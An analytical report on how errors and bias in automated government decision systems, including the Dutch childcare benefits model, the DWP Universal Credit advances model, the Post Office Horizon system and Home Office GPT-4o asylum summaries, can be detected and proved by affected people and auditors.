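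A group lawsuit isn't always necessary. Deanna Amato's individual test case brought down Robodebt, and the two South African organisations sued in the public interest. Class actions can also be slow. *Bauserman*, the main one against Michigan's agency, took over ten years by Gilman's count and ended in a $20 million settlement. Even when the same rule was applied to everyone, some individual questions remain, such as how much each Michigan claimant had been overpaid.

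### What court records leave out

The largest collection of such disputes comes from Gules-Guctas, who analysed 71 dockets (official court case records) from US federal and state courts in *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* In each case, somebody contested an algorithm-based decision about disability, unemployment or food benefits. Gules-Guctas found that results departed from the law when errors occurred in turning legal requirements into software, and attributed this to flawed data, poor design choices and inherent limits of the systems. Idaho's discarded records are an example of flawed data, and Michigan's averaging is an example of a poor design choice. An inherent limit might be that a system built on categories cannot take account of unusual circumstances.

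Because every dispute in the sample reached a court, the study can show how systems fail, but not how often they fail or which errors are easiest to prove. An earlier dissertation, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), helps explain which disputes get that far. Claimants need persistence and an available due process claim. They also tend to recognise an automated decision as wrong when it contradicts their past experience. Tammy Dobbs could compare her new allocation with the 56 hours of care a week she had received for years, but a first-time applicant who is refused has no earlier decision to use as a comparison.

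Lawyers also have more reason to take on an error that harms thousands of people in the same way. The 71 cases therefore probably over-represent replicable errors. A stochastic error could easily lead to only a single successful appeal, or the claimant could apply again, get the right answer and never learn what had happened. So a long list of lawsuits over replicable errors is only weak evidence that such errors are easier to catch.

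The dissertation also found that court cases revealed kinds of error that formal audits had missed. But before going to court, claimants had trouble establishing whether a decision was wrong, partly because agencies didn't explain the decision and hearings gave claimants little chance to question the system.

### When outsiders cannot see the formula

Sometimes outsiders can get around this by building their own version of a system. Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, and government software called BOSCO checks who qualifies. The conditions are public, so Civio, a Spanish transparency group, built its own online eligibility calculator. Civio reported that BOSCO was turning down some people who met the conditions, including some on widow's pensions.

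A mismatch like this shows that one of the two programs is wrong, but not which one, or where. In 2018 Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, which applies a few published rules. The government refused. Spain's transparency council ordered it to release technical documents but not the code, and two courts then ruled against Civio, accepting arguments about intellectual property and security. In September 2025, about seven years after the request, the Supreme Court overturned those rulings and held that Civio was entitled to the code.

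Arkansas also tried to keep secret an algorithm that flagged suspected fraud in unemployment claims. The state argued that it needed the secrecy for law enforcement. According to *Unemployment Benefits ID Checks*, the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected that argument five to two and ordered the state to release the information.

Teachers in Houston, Texas, would have needed more than source code to check their scores. Their school district rated them with a statistical model that compared their pupils' test results with its predictions, and the district could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS, the private company that owned the model, treated its workings as a trade secret and did not disclose them even to the district. The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal court ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that the union's due process claim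 could go to trial. The court found that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct and could not recompute them from the information they had.

The court also pointed out that the scores depended on one another. To correct one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which could have changed everyone else's score. So to reproduce a single score, a teacher would have needed the formula and the data on every other teacher. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

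Civio could rebuild BOSCO's rules because the government had published them as law. No law set out the weights in Houston's model or Idaho's formula, so outsiders had nothing to rebuild them from.

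## Learned models that give the same answer every time

The claimant who earned £13,000 can prove with payslips that £250 a week is wrong. Someone whom a fraud model picks for a check can prove only that they were honest. Their file is not evidence of a fault in the model, because every selection model picks some honest people. If a model is right about 30 of every 100 people it flags, for example, the other 70 have done nothing wrong.

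A model with frozen weights gives the same file the same score every time, as a formula does. But each score only estimates how often people with similar files turn out to have a problem, and nobody can check that estimate against one person's facts. Any unfairness lies in whom the model selects, so finding it usually requires comparing groups.

### How the Dutch model chose whom to check

The Netherlands introduced a childcare benefit in 2005. The tax authority pays parents in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so a family can end up owing money. From 2011 the government enforced the rules increasingly harshly. In April 2013 the authority started using a learned model, the "risk classification model", to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, relying mainly on an investigation by the Dutch Data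 Protection Authority.

The developers compared past applications that the tax authority had classified as correct or incorrect. The resulting model scored each new application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. It also suspended payments to the parents the model had selected.

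The model was "self-learning", meaning that it adjusted to new results without a programmer specifying each change, which can entrench a bias. Suppose that two groups each contain 1,000 families, and 10% of the applications in each group contain a mistake. Officials check 300 files from the first group and 100 from the second, and find 30 mistakes and 10. If the model treats every unchecked application as correct, it will estimate that mistakes are three times as common in the first group and select more of that group's files for checking. It is unclear whether the Dutch model did exactly this, but automatic approval made the authority less likely to find mistakes in low-scoring files.

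One risk factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak because a yes-or-no question about citizenship divides people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike.

Accounts differ on how the algorithm treated dual nationals. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, writes that it disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. But if the model used a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship, someone with both Dutch and Moroccan citizenship should count as Dutch. Amnesty's account of the model is probably more accurate, since it follows the regulator's findings, though dual nationals may have been checked more often for reasons outside the model.

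According to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, the authority admitted that since at least March 2016 the model had also given low earners higher scores and high earners lower ones, though the income thresholds varied.

The authority did not tell its officials why an application had scored high. An official who doesn't know that citizenship raised a score can't allow for that, and may keep looking until they find something.

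### What officials and the law added

Being selected was so damaging because officials could reclaim all the benefit they had already paid, and stop future payments, if a parent had forgotten to sign the childcare contract or had paid their own share of the costs late. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

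A fixed rule made this worse. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking what the parent had intended, and refused to let them repay in instalments.

The rule harmed the poorest families most because the state covered up to 96% of their childcare costs, compared with 33.3% for the richest. Suppose two families each spend €8,000 on childcare, both forget the same signature, and officials label both as fraudsters. The poorer family has to repay €7,680 at once, while the richer one owes €2,664 and can still ask to pay in instalments. This error was as replicable as any in Robodebt, and machine learning did not cause it.

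Officials themselves also selected people by nationality. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

The model can't account for all of the damage. Bouwmeester describes the anti-fraud policy as based on the algorithm, and puts the number of people wrongly labelled as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018 at about 26,000, but the model only came into use in 2013. If the authority had picked families at random, the same rules would still have ruined people over a missing signature, though fewer of them would have been foreigners. If a high score had led only to a letter asking for the signature, the biased model would have done far less harm.

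Parliament and the courts could have restrained the authority. Bouwmeester argues that weaknesses in both helped the scandal begin and last as long as it did.

### How the Dutch case came to light

| What came to light | When | Through whom |
|---|---|---|
| Disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families | August 2017 | National Ombudsman |
| How the model used citizenship | July 2020 | Data Protection Authority |
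| The wider failure of fraud policy | December 2020 | Parliamentary committee |
| The model's use of income | November 2021 | The news organisations Trouw and RTL Nieuws |

The harsh recoveries became known first, probably because parents could see them in their own letters. Four government advisory bodies also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The scandal reached the wider public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021, after promising to compensate the parents.

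The model's criteria took longer to become public. Parents, journalists and members of parliament could not get meaningful information about how the model worked, or even learn that it existed. The regulator published its findings in the month the authority stopped using the model, more than seven years after it came into use. The income factor became public 16 months later, although the authority had used it in every score.

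### What a comparison of groups found in Britain

Britain's DWP has published much more about its Universal Credit advances model, though it took years to do so. The Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* says the charity believes the first official confirmation came in July 2022, when the department's accounts and a National Audit Office report both mentioned a trial. In February 2024 the department compared the model's effects on different groups. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the public learned of this analysis only because the Public Law Project obtained it through a freedom of information request.

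*Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, July 2025) gives a fuller analysis, covering requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred people to staff and how often staff then refused the advance, which the department counts as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
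|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Claimants aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

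No claimant could have discovered any of this from their own case. Few would have had much reason to look, because people whom the model referred and staff then approved typically got their money one day later than others, a much smaller harm than the Dutch suspensions. A refusal is more serious, though the claimant can ask again. Trendall reports that the model led to about 7,000 refusals over three years and directly saved less than £5 million.

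### Which of these gaps are errors?

The department considers two ratios on the same side of 1 a good sign for a group. By that test, the results for couples were fine, but those for non-UK nationals and older claimants needed attention. The department decided to retrain the model.

The test is questionable. When the model referred a couple, it was only about a quarter as likely to be right as when it referred a single claimant. If more than about 21% of referrals of single claimants were correct, couples were more likely than single claimants to be wrongly referred, even though the model referred them less often. The test can't detect this because both of the couples' ratios are below 1.

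For non-UK nationals, multiplying the two ratios gives about 2.2, which means that the model referred about 2.2 times as many requests per applicant that staff later refused as it did for UK nationals. The referral ratio of 2.27 can therefore be defended if referrals should be in proportion to the fraud they uncover, but not if honest people should face the same risk of a check whatever their nationality, because the share of applicants whom the model referred and staff then cleared was also at least 2.27 times as high among non-UK nationals. Even with all the data, an auditor has to choose between these standards before calling the gap an error.

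Both calculations also assume that the staff decided correctly. If the staff refused honest foreigners too readily, perhaps because the documents were unfamiliar, those refusals would count as successes for the model.

The department takes some precautions against this. It sends staff a random sample of low-scoring requests as well as the high-scoring ones, and does not tell them the score or whether the model made the referral. Staff therefore have less reason to presume guilt than the Dutch officials, who knew that an application had scored high but not why. The random sample also reveals some of the fraud that the model misses, which helps prevent the feedback problem in the example of the two groups of families. However, staff can't easily notice a pattern in the model's referrals.

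The comparison leaves out some groups because the department uses answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of people have responded, and too few of the people the model flagged did so. Of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, the department could measure only age. Amnesty International said in evidence to MPs, quoted by Trendall, that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

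### Bias without a nationality field

An auditor can test a frozen model efficiently by taking a real file, changing one answer and running it again. With the Dutch model, changing "yes" to "no" for citizenship should have raised the score, and two runs would have proved the cause because nothing else in the file had changed. With a language model, the auditor would have to run each version many times to separate the effect of citizenship from ordinary variation between runs. In this respect, replicability makes an error easier to prove, provided that the auditor can run the model and knows what to change.

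The test works only for facts that the model uses. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes an inquiry by the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain. During discussions with the department, the watchdog's staff saw classified information and were satisfied that the Advances model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The watchdog concluded that the model put EU citizens with rights under the Brexit agreements at no increased risk of disadvantage, and in August 2026 it decided to take no further action.

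But a model can score foreigners differently without using nationality. It might, for example, give a higher score to people with a short employment record in Britain, which many recent arrivals have. Changing the nationality on a file would then have no effect, and only a comparison of many people would reveal the gap. The watchdog may have seen other evidence, and the published ratio of 2.27 covers all foreign nationals, not just EU citizens. Still, leaving nationality out of the model does not rule out the model as a cause of that ratio.

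### A new model for choosing claims to review

The department is now testing an AI model on people who already receive Universal Credit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model identifies claims for review. The department says the model will only help select cases and staff will make all the decisions, but researchers have warned that it could disadvantage some claimants.

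These checks are called Targeted Case Reviews. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, trace the scheme's rapid expansion since 2022 and expect it to reach millions of claimants. According to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, the department already used automation and data matching to choose the claims, and estimated that about 30% of those reviewed were incorrect. So most people reviewed have nothing wrong with their claim, but they still have to produce documents, and Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department gives them little explanation. The campaign group also obtained internal analyses showing disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness across the Advances model and several pilot models.

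An MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year, and at what rate for each protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister's reply on 22 October that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be consistent with how both models work, since they send cases to staff for a check that is not formally a fraud investigation. But the reply gave no figures, so the MP could not make the comparison between groups that could reveal a biased model.

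The test is a good opportunity to make that comparison. Suppose reviews find a mistake in 30% of the claims the model picks from one group and 25% of those it picks from another. With the same significance level and power as for world C, an auditor would need about 1,250 reviewed claims from each group to detect the difference. A welfare-rights adviser with a few dozen clients could never collect that many, but the department could do so fairly quickly.

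### When retraining removes the evidence

A learned model gives a claim the same score only until developers retrain it, usually on newer data. The score can then change. Suppose the old version gave someone's claim 0.72, just over the 0.70 threshold for a check, and the new version gives it 0.64. If the agency reruns the claim on the new version, it will find no reason for the check the person went through.

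A person's score can change when a model is updated, even if the new version is no more accurate overall, because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Researchers call this multiplicity. A changed score therefore does not prove that the old one was wrong.

Finding a bias in a model can make it harder to prove that the bias affected an individual case. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP's entry on the government's transparency register, the department retrains the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment identifies disparities. Retraining is a sensible way to protect future claimants, but unless the department keeps the old version, the people with the best reason to question their past scores can no longer reproduce them.

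To do so, an agency would need the old weights and threshold, the claim as it stood at the time, and a record of which model version scored it. The DWP withholds the version number, one of 17 fields that Trendall counted as redacted in the register entry. The department believes such details could help fraudsters. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the weights and the list of risk factors, but a fraudster would learn very little from the version number alone, and a claimant or tribunal could use it to ask for the right model.

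The Dutch model may have been even harder to reconstruct, because it adjusted itself over time and its income thresholds varied. To rerun a 2014 application in 2020, an investigator would have needed the model as it was on the day it scored that application.

Evidence about groups lasts longer than evidence about individuals. The DWP could calculate its ratios from records of whom the model had referred and what staff had decided, even after deleting the model. Those records can show that a past version referred foreigners 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but not which of those foreigners it would not have referred if they had been British.

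## Errors that come and go: Horizon and asylum adjudication

Governments have only a few years' experience with language models, but much longer experience with irregular errors from faulty accounting software and human judgment. For two decades, Britain's Post Office relied on a computer system called Horizon, whose faults affected some branches on some days. In the United States, officials who decide asylum claims reach very different results in similar cases.

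Horizon and asylum adjudication are cases from outside welfare and tax. Horizon kept shop accounts, but the Post Office is state-owned and prosecuted people based on those accounts. The case shows what happens to people accused using computer records when they can't reproduce the fault. Asylum decisions mostly involve no software, but records of hundreds of thousands of them let researchers measure variation that no single applicant could see.

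### The transfer that Horizon counted four times

Sub-postmasters run local branches under contract to the Post Office. From 2000, Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less at the end of a four- or five-week trading period, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. It also prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

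In December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled on whether Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. His *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes the Dalmellington bug, named after the branch where it came to light. It affected sub-postmasters who used Horizon to transfer cash to a part-time service they also ran in a remote area, perhaps from a van or a village hall.

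The error occurred after Horizon automatically logged a user out. The log-out routine should have closed the earlier log-on routine, but left it on a list of unfinished processes. When the user logged back in and recorded a transfer, Horizon left the screen open because the list still contained an unfinished process. Each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. At Dalmellington, in October 2015, the sub-postmaster transferred £8,000 and pressed Enter three more times. Horizon recorded £32,000, which created a £24,000 discrepancy in the accounts.

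A sub-postmaster who tried the same transfer after an ordinary log-on would have seen Horizon work correctly. An engineer who could recreate the machine's state could therefore replicate the error, but it was stochastic for a user who could only repeat the transaction.

Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, later counted 112 possible incidents between 2010 and 2015. Sub-postmasters or the Post Office had corrected 108 of them at the time, and Fraser found no evidence that this bug ultimately cost any sub-postmaster money. But neither company knew until late 2015 that a bug was responsible, because a repeated transfer looks exactly like one that somebody entered twice by mistake. According to the Post Office's expert, staff used the procedure for correcting such errors about 20,000 times a year, so the seven incidents in 2013 would have been very hard to spot.

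The Callendar Square bug depended on conditions that no user could have recreated. Until 2010, each counter in a branch kept a copy of the branch's transactions and exchanged updates with the others. The messaging software sometimes failed to release an internal lock, so the updates stopped for a while. If a sub-postmaster moved cash between two stock units (separate sets of cash and stock within a branch) during that time, Horizon could count the transfer twice. Repeating the same steps later would probably give the right result, as with Gray's Heisenbugs. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that the problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

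Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries. One fault appeared briefly in 2003, while others recurred between 2010 and 2018. Some entries cover several faults and a few had no effect on branch accounts, but Fraser estimated that about 30 bugs could affect those accounts.

### Why sub-postmasters could not prove a fault

Sub-postmasters usually discovered a shortfall at the end of the trading period, perhaps weeks after the transaction that caused it. They could view their transaction logs in Horizon for only 42 days, later 60, and print them on till rolls. A witness compared the length of the roll for one busy day to the size of the courtroom.

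Only audit data held by Fujitsu showed which keys someone had pressed, and the Post Office had to request it under a contract that set charges for requests. Even with full access, Fujitsu's engineers sometimes needed more than a year to work out what had happened. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and these could look like the sub-postmaster's own.

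*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes the testimony of Latif, a sub-postmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others. Latif said that £2,000 had disappeared from the system during a routine transfer between terminals. A Post Office witness replied, in effect, that this couldn't have happened if Latif had followed the correct steps. Fraser accepted Latif's account. Demonstrating those steps would have been a fair test if Horizon had made the same mistake every time, but with an intermittent fault, a demonstration shows only how the system normally behaves.

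The best evidence was in Fujitsu's Known Error Log, where support staff recorded symptoms users had reported and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log in 2017, and its barrister, relying on what Fujitsu had said, told the court that it covered things like a printer that needed a kick. But the log contained many problems that could affect branch accounts, and it led the experts on both sides to the bugs they identified. It also referred to separate records of individual investigations. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 of those records two weeks before the experts' reports were due, and about 5,000 more log entries after the trial ended.

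So intermittent faults can leave a clear trail if somebody collects the symptoms in one place. The causes given in the records were less reliable than the symptoms. Fujitsu sometimes blamed the user even when the record noted that an engineer or one of the Post Office's own auditors had seen the problem and ruled out user error. An outsider who counted only the official causes would have missed the pattern.

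### The presumption that computers work properly

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Then, as Horizon was reaching the branches, the law changed to presume that computers work unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by the legal research institute IALS, traces the rule to a 1997 proposal by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The Commission proposed that courts presume "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" and made clear that this included computers.

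Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* notes that the presumption speeds up cases and avoids technical argument about whether a system is reliable. In principle it should also be easy to displace. Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the threshold for a challenge is low, and that if the challenge succeeds, the party relying on the record has to prove that it is sound. But a sub-postmaster needed some evidence of a fault to mount that challenge, and nearly all of it was in records that Fujitsu held.

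The presumption also makes it easy to mistake a low error rate per transaction for a low chance that software caused a particular shortfall. Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day. If one in 10 million went wrong and left a branch short, the system would be right about almost every transaction and still cause about 220 shortfalls a year. If theft and carelessness caused another 1,980, software would be responsible for one shortfall in ten, which is far too many to convict someone because of a shortfall alone. At the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon bug. Fraser disagreed. Even if the comparison had been accurate, it would have applied to sub-postmasters in general, whereas a court sees only those whose accounts are already short.

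Reform has been slow. Expert recommendations requested by the ministry and published by IALS in 2020 called for anyone relying on computer evidence to first disclose records such as known-error logs. More than four years later, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether the presumption introduced in 2000 was still fit for purpose. One difficulty is deciding which evidence a reform should cover. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports that the government was considering a distinction between records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and ordinary digital evidence such as text messages, because it worried that prosecutors would otherwise have to prove that every device worked. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in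 a digital age* called for urgent reform after the public inquiry into Horizon published its first volume of findings. In September 2026 the government's page still listed the ministry's request for views as closed, with no outcome, so the presumption apparently still applies.

### How separate complaints became one case

In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, one of whom, Alan Bates, helped found a campaign group. It took until March 2017 for the High Court to make a Group Litigation Order, which lets a judge manage claims together if they raise common or related issues. Eventually 555 people took part.

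Their shortfalls had more than one cause. In May 2000 a discrepancy of £6,343.07 in one branch inexplicably doubled to £12,686.14. In 2018 a delivery of foreign currency worth £6,219.81 appeared in another branch's accounts as £12,439.62. The claimants' barrister took the court through a series of such cases, and the Post Office's barrister objected that they were "individual instances of individual problems".

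Fraser held that it did not matter whether the doubling had one cause or several, because the court had to decide how reliable Horizon was. He found that the first version was "not remotely robust" and that the one used from 2010 to 2017 was only slightly better, but both experts agreed that the version used since then was relatively robust.

People harmed by a language model's varied mistakes might, like the Horizon claimants, be able to ask a court whether the system was reliable enough for the agency to act on its output, without first showing that one fault had affected them all. But such a ruling settles less than one that rejects a formula such as income averaging. Fraser's ruling established that Horizon could have caused a shortfall, but not what had caused each claimant's. The parties had already agreed to settle for £57.75 million, so no court tried those individual claims in the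 group case.

### Did Horizon last because of concealment?

Robodebt's error was perfectly consistent, and officials still kept it going. Perhaps Horizon also lasted because officials kept it going, and the irregularity of its faults made little difference.

In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on an article about Horizon, the company's branch accounting system. A senior colleague ordered an urgent review but told staff to "stand down" later that day. That month the board approved a strategy that described the company's IT as not fit for purpose, while its solicitors were telling the sub-postmasters suing it that shortfalls most likely came from human error or dishonesty. Mr Justice Fraser, the judge in that case, found records in which Fujitsu staff debated whether to tell the Post Office or sub-postmasters about problems.

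The explanation fits the Callendar Square bug, which Fujitsu knew about for years without telling sub-postmasters, as far as Fraser could tell. But it doesn't explain why the Dalmellington bug survived from 2010 to 2015, because neither company knew there was a bug to conceal.

A third fault, the Suspense Account bug, lasted mainly because nobody investigated it. Records from late 2010 that Horizon should have deleted reappeared in 14 branches' accounts at the same point in the following year's cycle. The two branches with the largest discrepancies complained to the Post Office, which wrote off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to investigate. A year later the records reappeared again, and a branch's complaint reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013. Its engineers had found the cause by 28 February.

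Horizon's irregular faults were also easier to conceal. If Horizon had doubled every cash transfer in every branch, thousands of people would have noticed within days, and the Post Office could hardly have blamed them all. Because the faults were scattered, the Post Office could treat each shortfall as one person's carelessness or theft. Robodebt lasted less than five years under heavy criticism, while nearly 20 years passed between Horizon's introduction and Fraser's ruling, though the comparison is rough because Robodebt harmed far more people. Concealment probably explains much of Horizon's later history, but a consistent fault would have been much harder to keep hidden.

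The two problems need different reforms. According to National Technology News, changing the presumption would not protect anyone from a party that misleads the court. It could help a defendant facing an organisation that doesn't know about its own bug, but only if the new rule also required disclosure of error records.

### Refugee Roulette

An asylum applicant in the United States may go before an asylum officer, an immigration judge, an appeals board and finally a federal court. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared results at all four levels, using records of 133,000 decisions by asylum officers, 140,000 by immigration judges, 126,000 by the appeals board and 4,215 by the federal appeals courts. The judges' decisions dated from January 2000 to August 2004.

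The most striking differences were between adjudicators in the same court or office. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In one regional asylum office, officers' approval rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

A clerk normally assigned cases at random, so over many cases the judges in a court should have received similar mixes of strong and weak claims. Suppose the two Miami judges had each heard 50 Colombian cases and had the same underlying grant rate, halfway between 5% and 88%. The gap between their observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The actual gap of 83 points would be more than eight standard deviations, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

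If each claim had a single right answer, one or both judges made many mistakes. Had both judges decided the same 100 claims at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83, and one of them would have been wrong each time. That makes at least 83 errors in 200 decisions, or 41.5%. But we can't tell from these figures which judge made them. The first may have been far too strict, the second far too generous, or both.

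*Refugee Roulette* also found that grant rates varied with the judge's gender and earlier career, and with whether the applicant had a lawyer. Female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges granted 37.3%. Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6% of the time, and those without one won 16.3% of the time. This last gap is harder to interpret because lawyers may choose stronger cases.

Later work found the same pattern. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 19 immigration courts using records from 1994 to 2007. In 14 of them, people who had applied for asylum before the government tried to deport them were at least four times as likely to win before the most generous judge as before the strictest. Its 2016 follow-up still found large differences between judges after adjusting for characteristics of the applicant and the case.

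The study recommended better training and stronger appeals, but rejected quotas for how many claims an official should grant. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, was more cautious. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports his view that some inconsistency may have to be tolerated and that drastic responses would be a mistake.

### Differences between judges and within one judge

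*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides unwanted variation in judgment into several types. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, such as 5% and 88%, and it may be stable, since a strict judge may be strict every day. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges rank cases. For example, one judge may be harsher than colleagues on political claims but more lenient on religious ones. Part of this is a stable feature of the judge. The rest is occasion noise, which makes the same judge decide the same case differently at different times, perhaps because of mood, fatigue or the previous case.

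The types combine as squares, like independent errors in measurement:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The book illustrates this with a study in which 208 US federal judges each sentenced 16 invented offenders. The average sentence was 7.0 years. Level noise had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, and the two kinds of pattern noise together had another 2.4, for a total of √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 years. Each judge saw each case only once, so the study couldn't separate occasion noise from a judge's stable preferences.

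There is some evidence of occasion noise in asylum decisions. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported in 2016 that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they had granted the previous one. This effect is small compared with the differences between judges, but it reflects only one possible cause of day-to-day variation.

Published outcome data can easily miss the rest. Suppose two courts each have ten judges and assign claims to them at random. In the first, five judges grant every claim and five refuse every claim. In the second, every judge in effect tosses a coin for each claim.

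| | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's chance of asylum before assignment | 50% | 50% |
| Grant rates of individual judges | 0% or 100% | About 50% for all |
| Same judge decides the same claim again | Same result | Different result half the time |

Applicants' outcomes depend equally on chance in both courts, but a study like that of Ramji-Nogales and colleagues would reveal this only in the first. In the second, the judges grant asylum at nearly identical rates, so their decisions would look consistent.

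An agency that used one language model for all its cases would have the same problem as the second court. The model's run-to-run variation is a form of occasion noise, and the agency would have no stricter or more lenient decision-maker to compare the model with. But an auditor can rerun the model on the same file, whereas a human judge asked to decide the same case again would probably remember it.

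## Language models in asylum and benefits casework

Since April 2026, officials who decide asylum claims in Britain have been able to read an AI summary of the claimant's interview. The Home Office, the interior ministry that employs them, could run the same interview through the model repeatedly, but claimants can't, and the department doesn't tell them it used a model. The public knows about the tool's errors only from a pilot, MPs' questions and freedom of information requests.

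### What the Home Office's two tools do

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model behind both of the department's asylum tools. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool, which all decision-makers have had since July 2025, answers questions about conditions in a claimant's country by finding and summarising the department's country notes.

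Officials make every decision on asylum claims, and a minister said in a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), that they must read all the evidence first. A spokesperson later said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Open Rights Group objects that the model can leave out or reframe facts before the official decides.

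Errors in the search tool should be easier to check than errors in the summaries. The tool gives references, and the country notes are public, so a lawyer who doubts a statement in a refusal letter can look it up. The summaries come from confidential interviews, and in the pilot they had no references to the transcript.

### What the pilot could show

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summary tool in 2024. In the first, 60 officials used it and 15 did not. Technical specialists read every summary beforehand and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials using the remaining summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, or 32%. But 23% of users were not fully confident in the information, probably about six people, since only 26 answered the survey.

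Reviewers then found similar quality in a sample of decisions from both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected quality. However, the pilot could not show how a bad summary affects a decision, because the specialists had already removed the ones they recognised as bad. The pilot was also small, with 334 cases logged with the tool and 95 without. If about a quarter of decisions normally fall short of the quality standard, the groups would have had to differ by at least about 14 percentage points for even a review of all 429 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

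The evaluation called for continuous monitoring in any wider rollout, and for a full evaluation afterwards.

### Spot checks after the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the results, which were worse than the pilot's.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Spot checks, April to July 2026 |
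|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them, before officials saw them | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% after a second |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or poor factual consistency |

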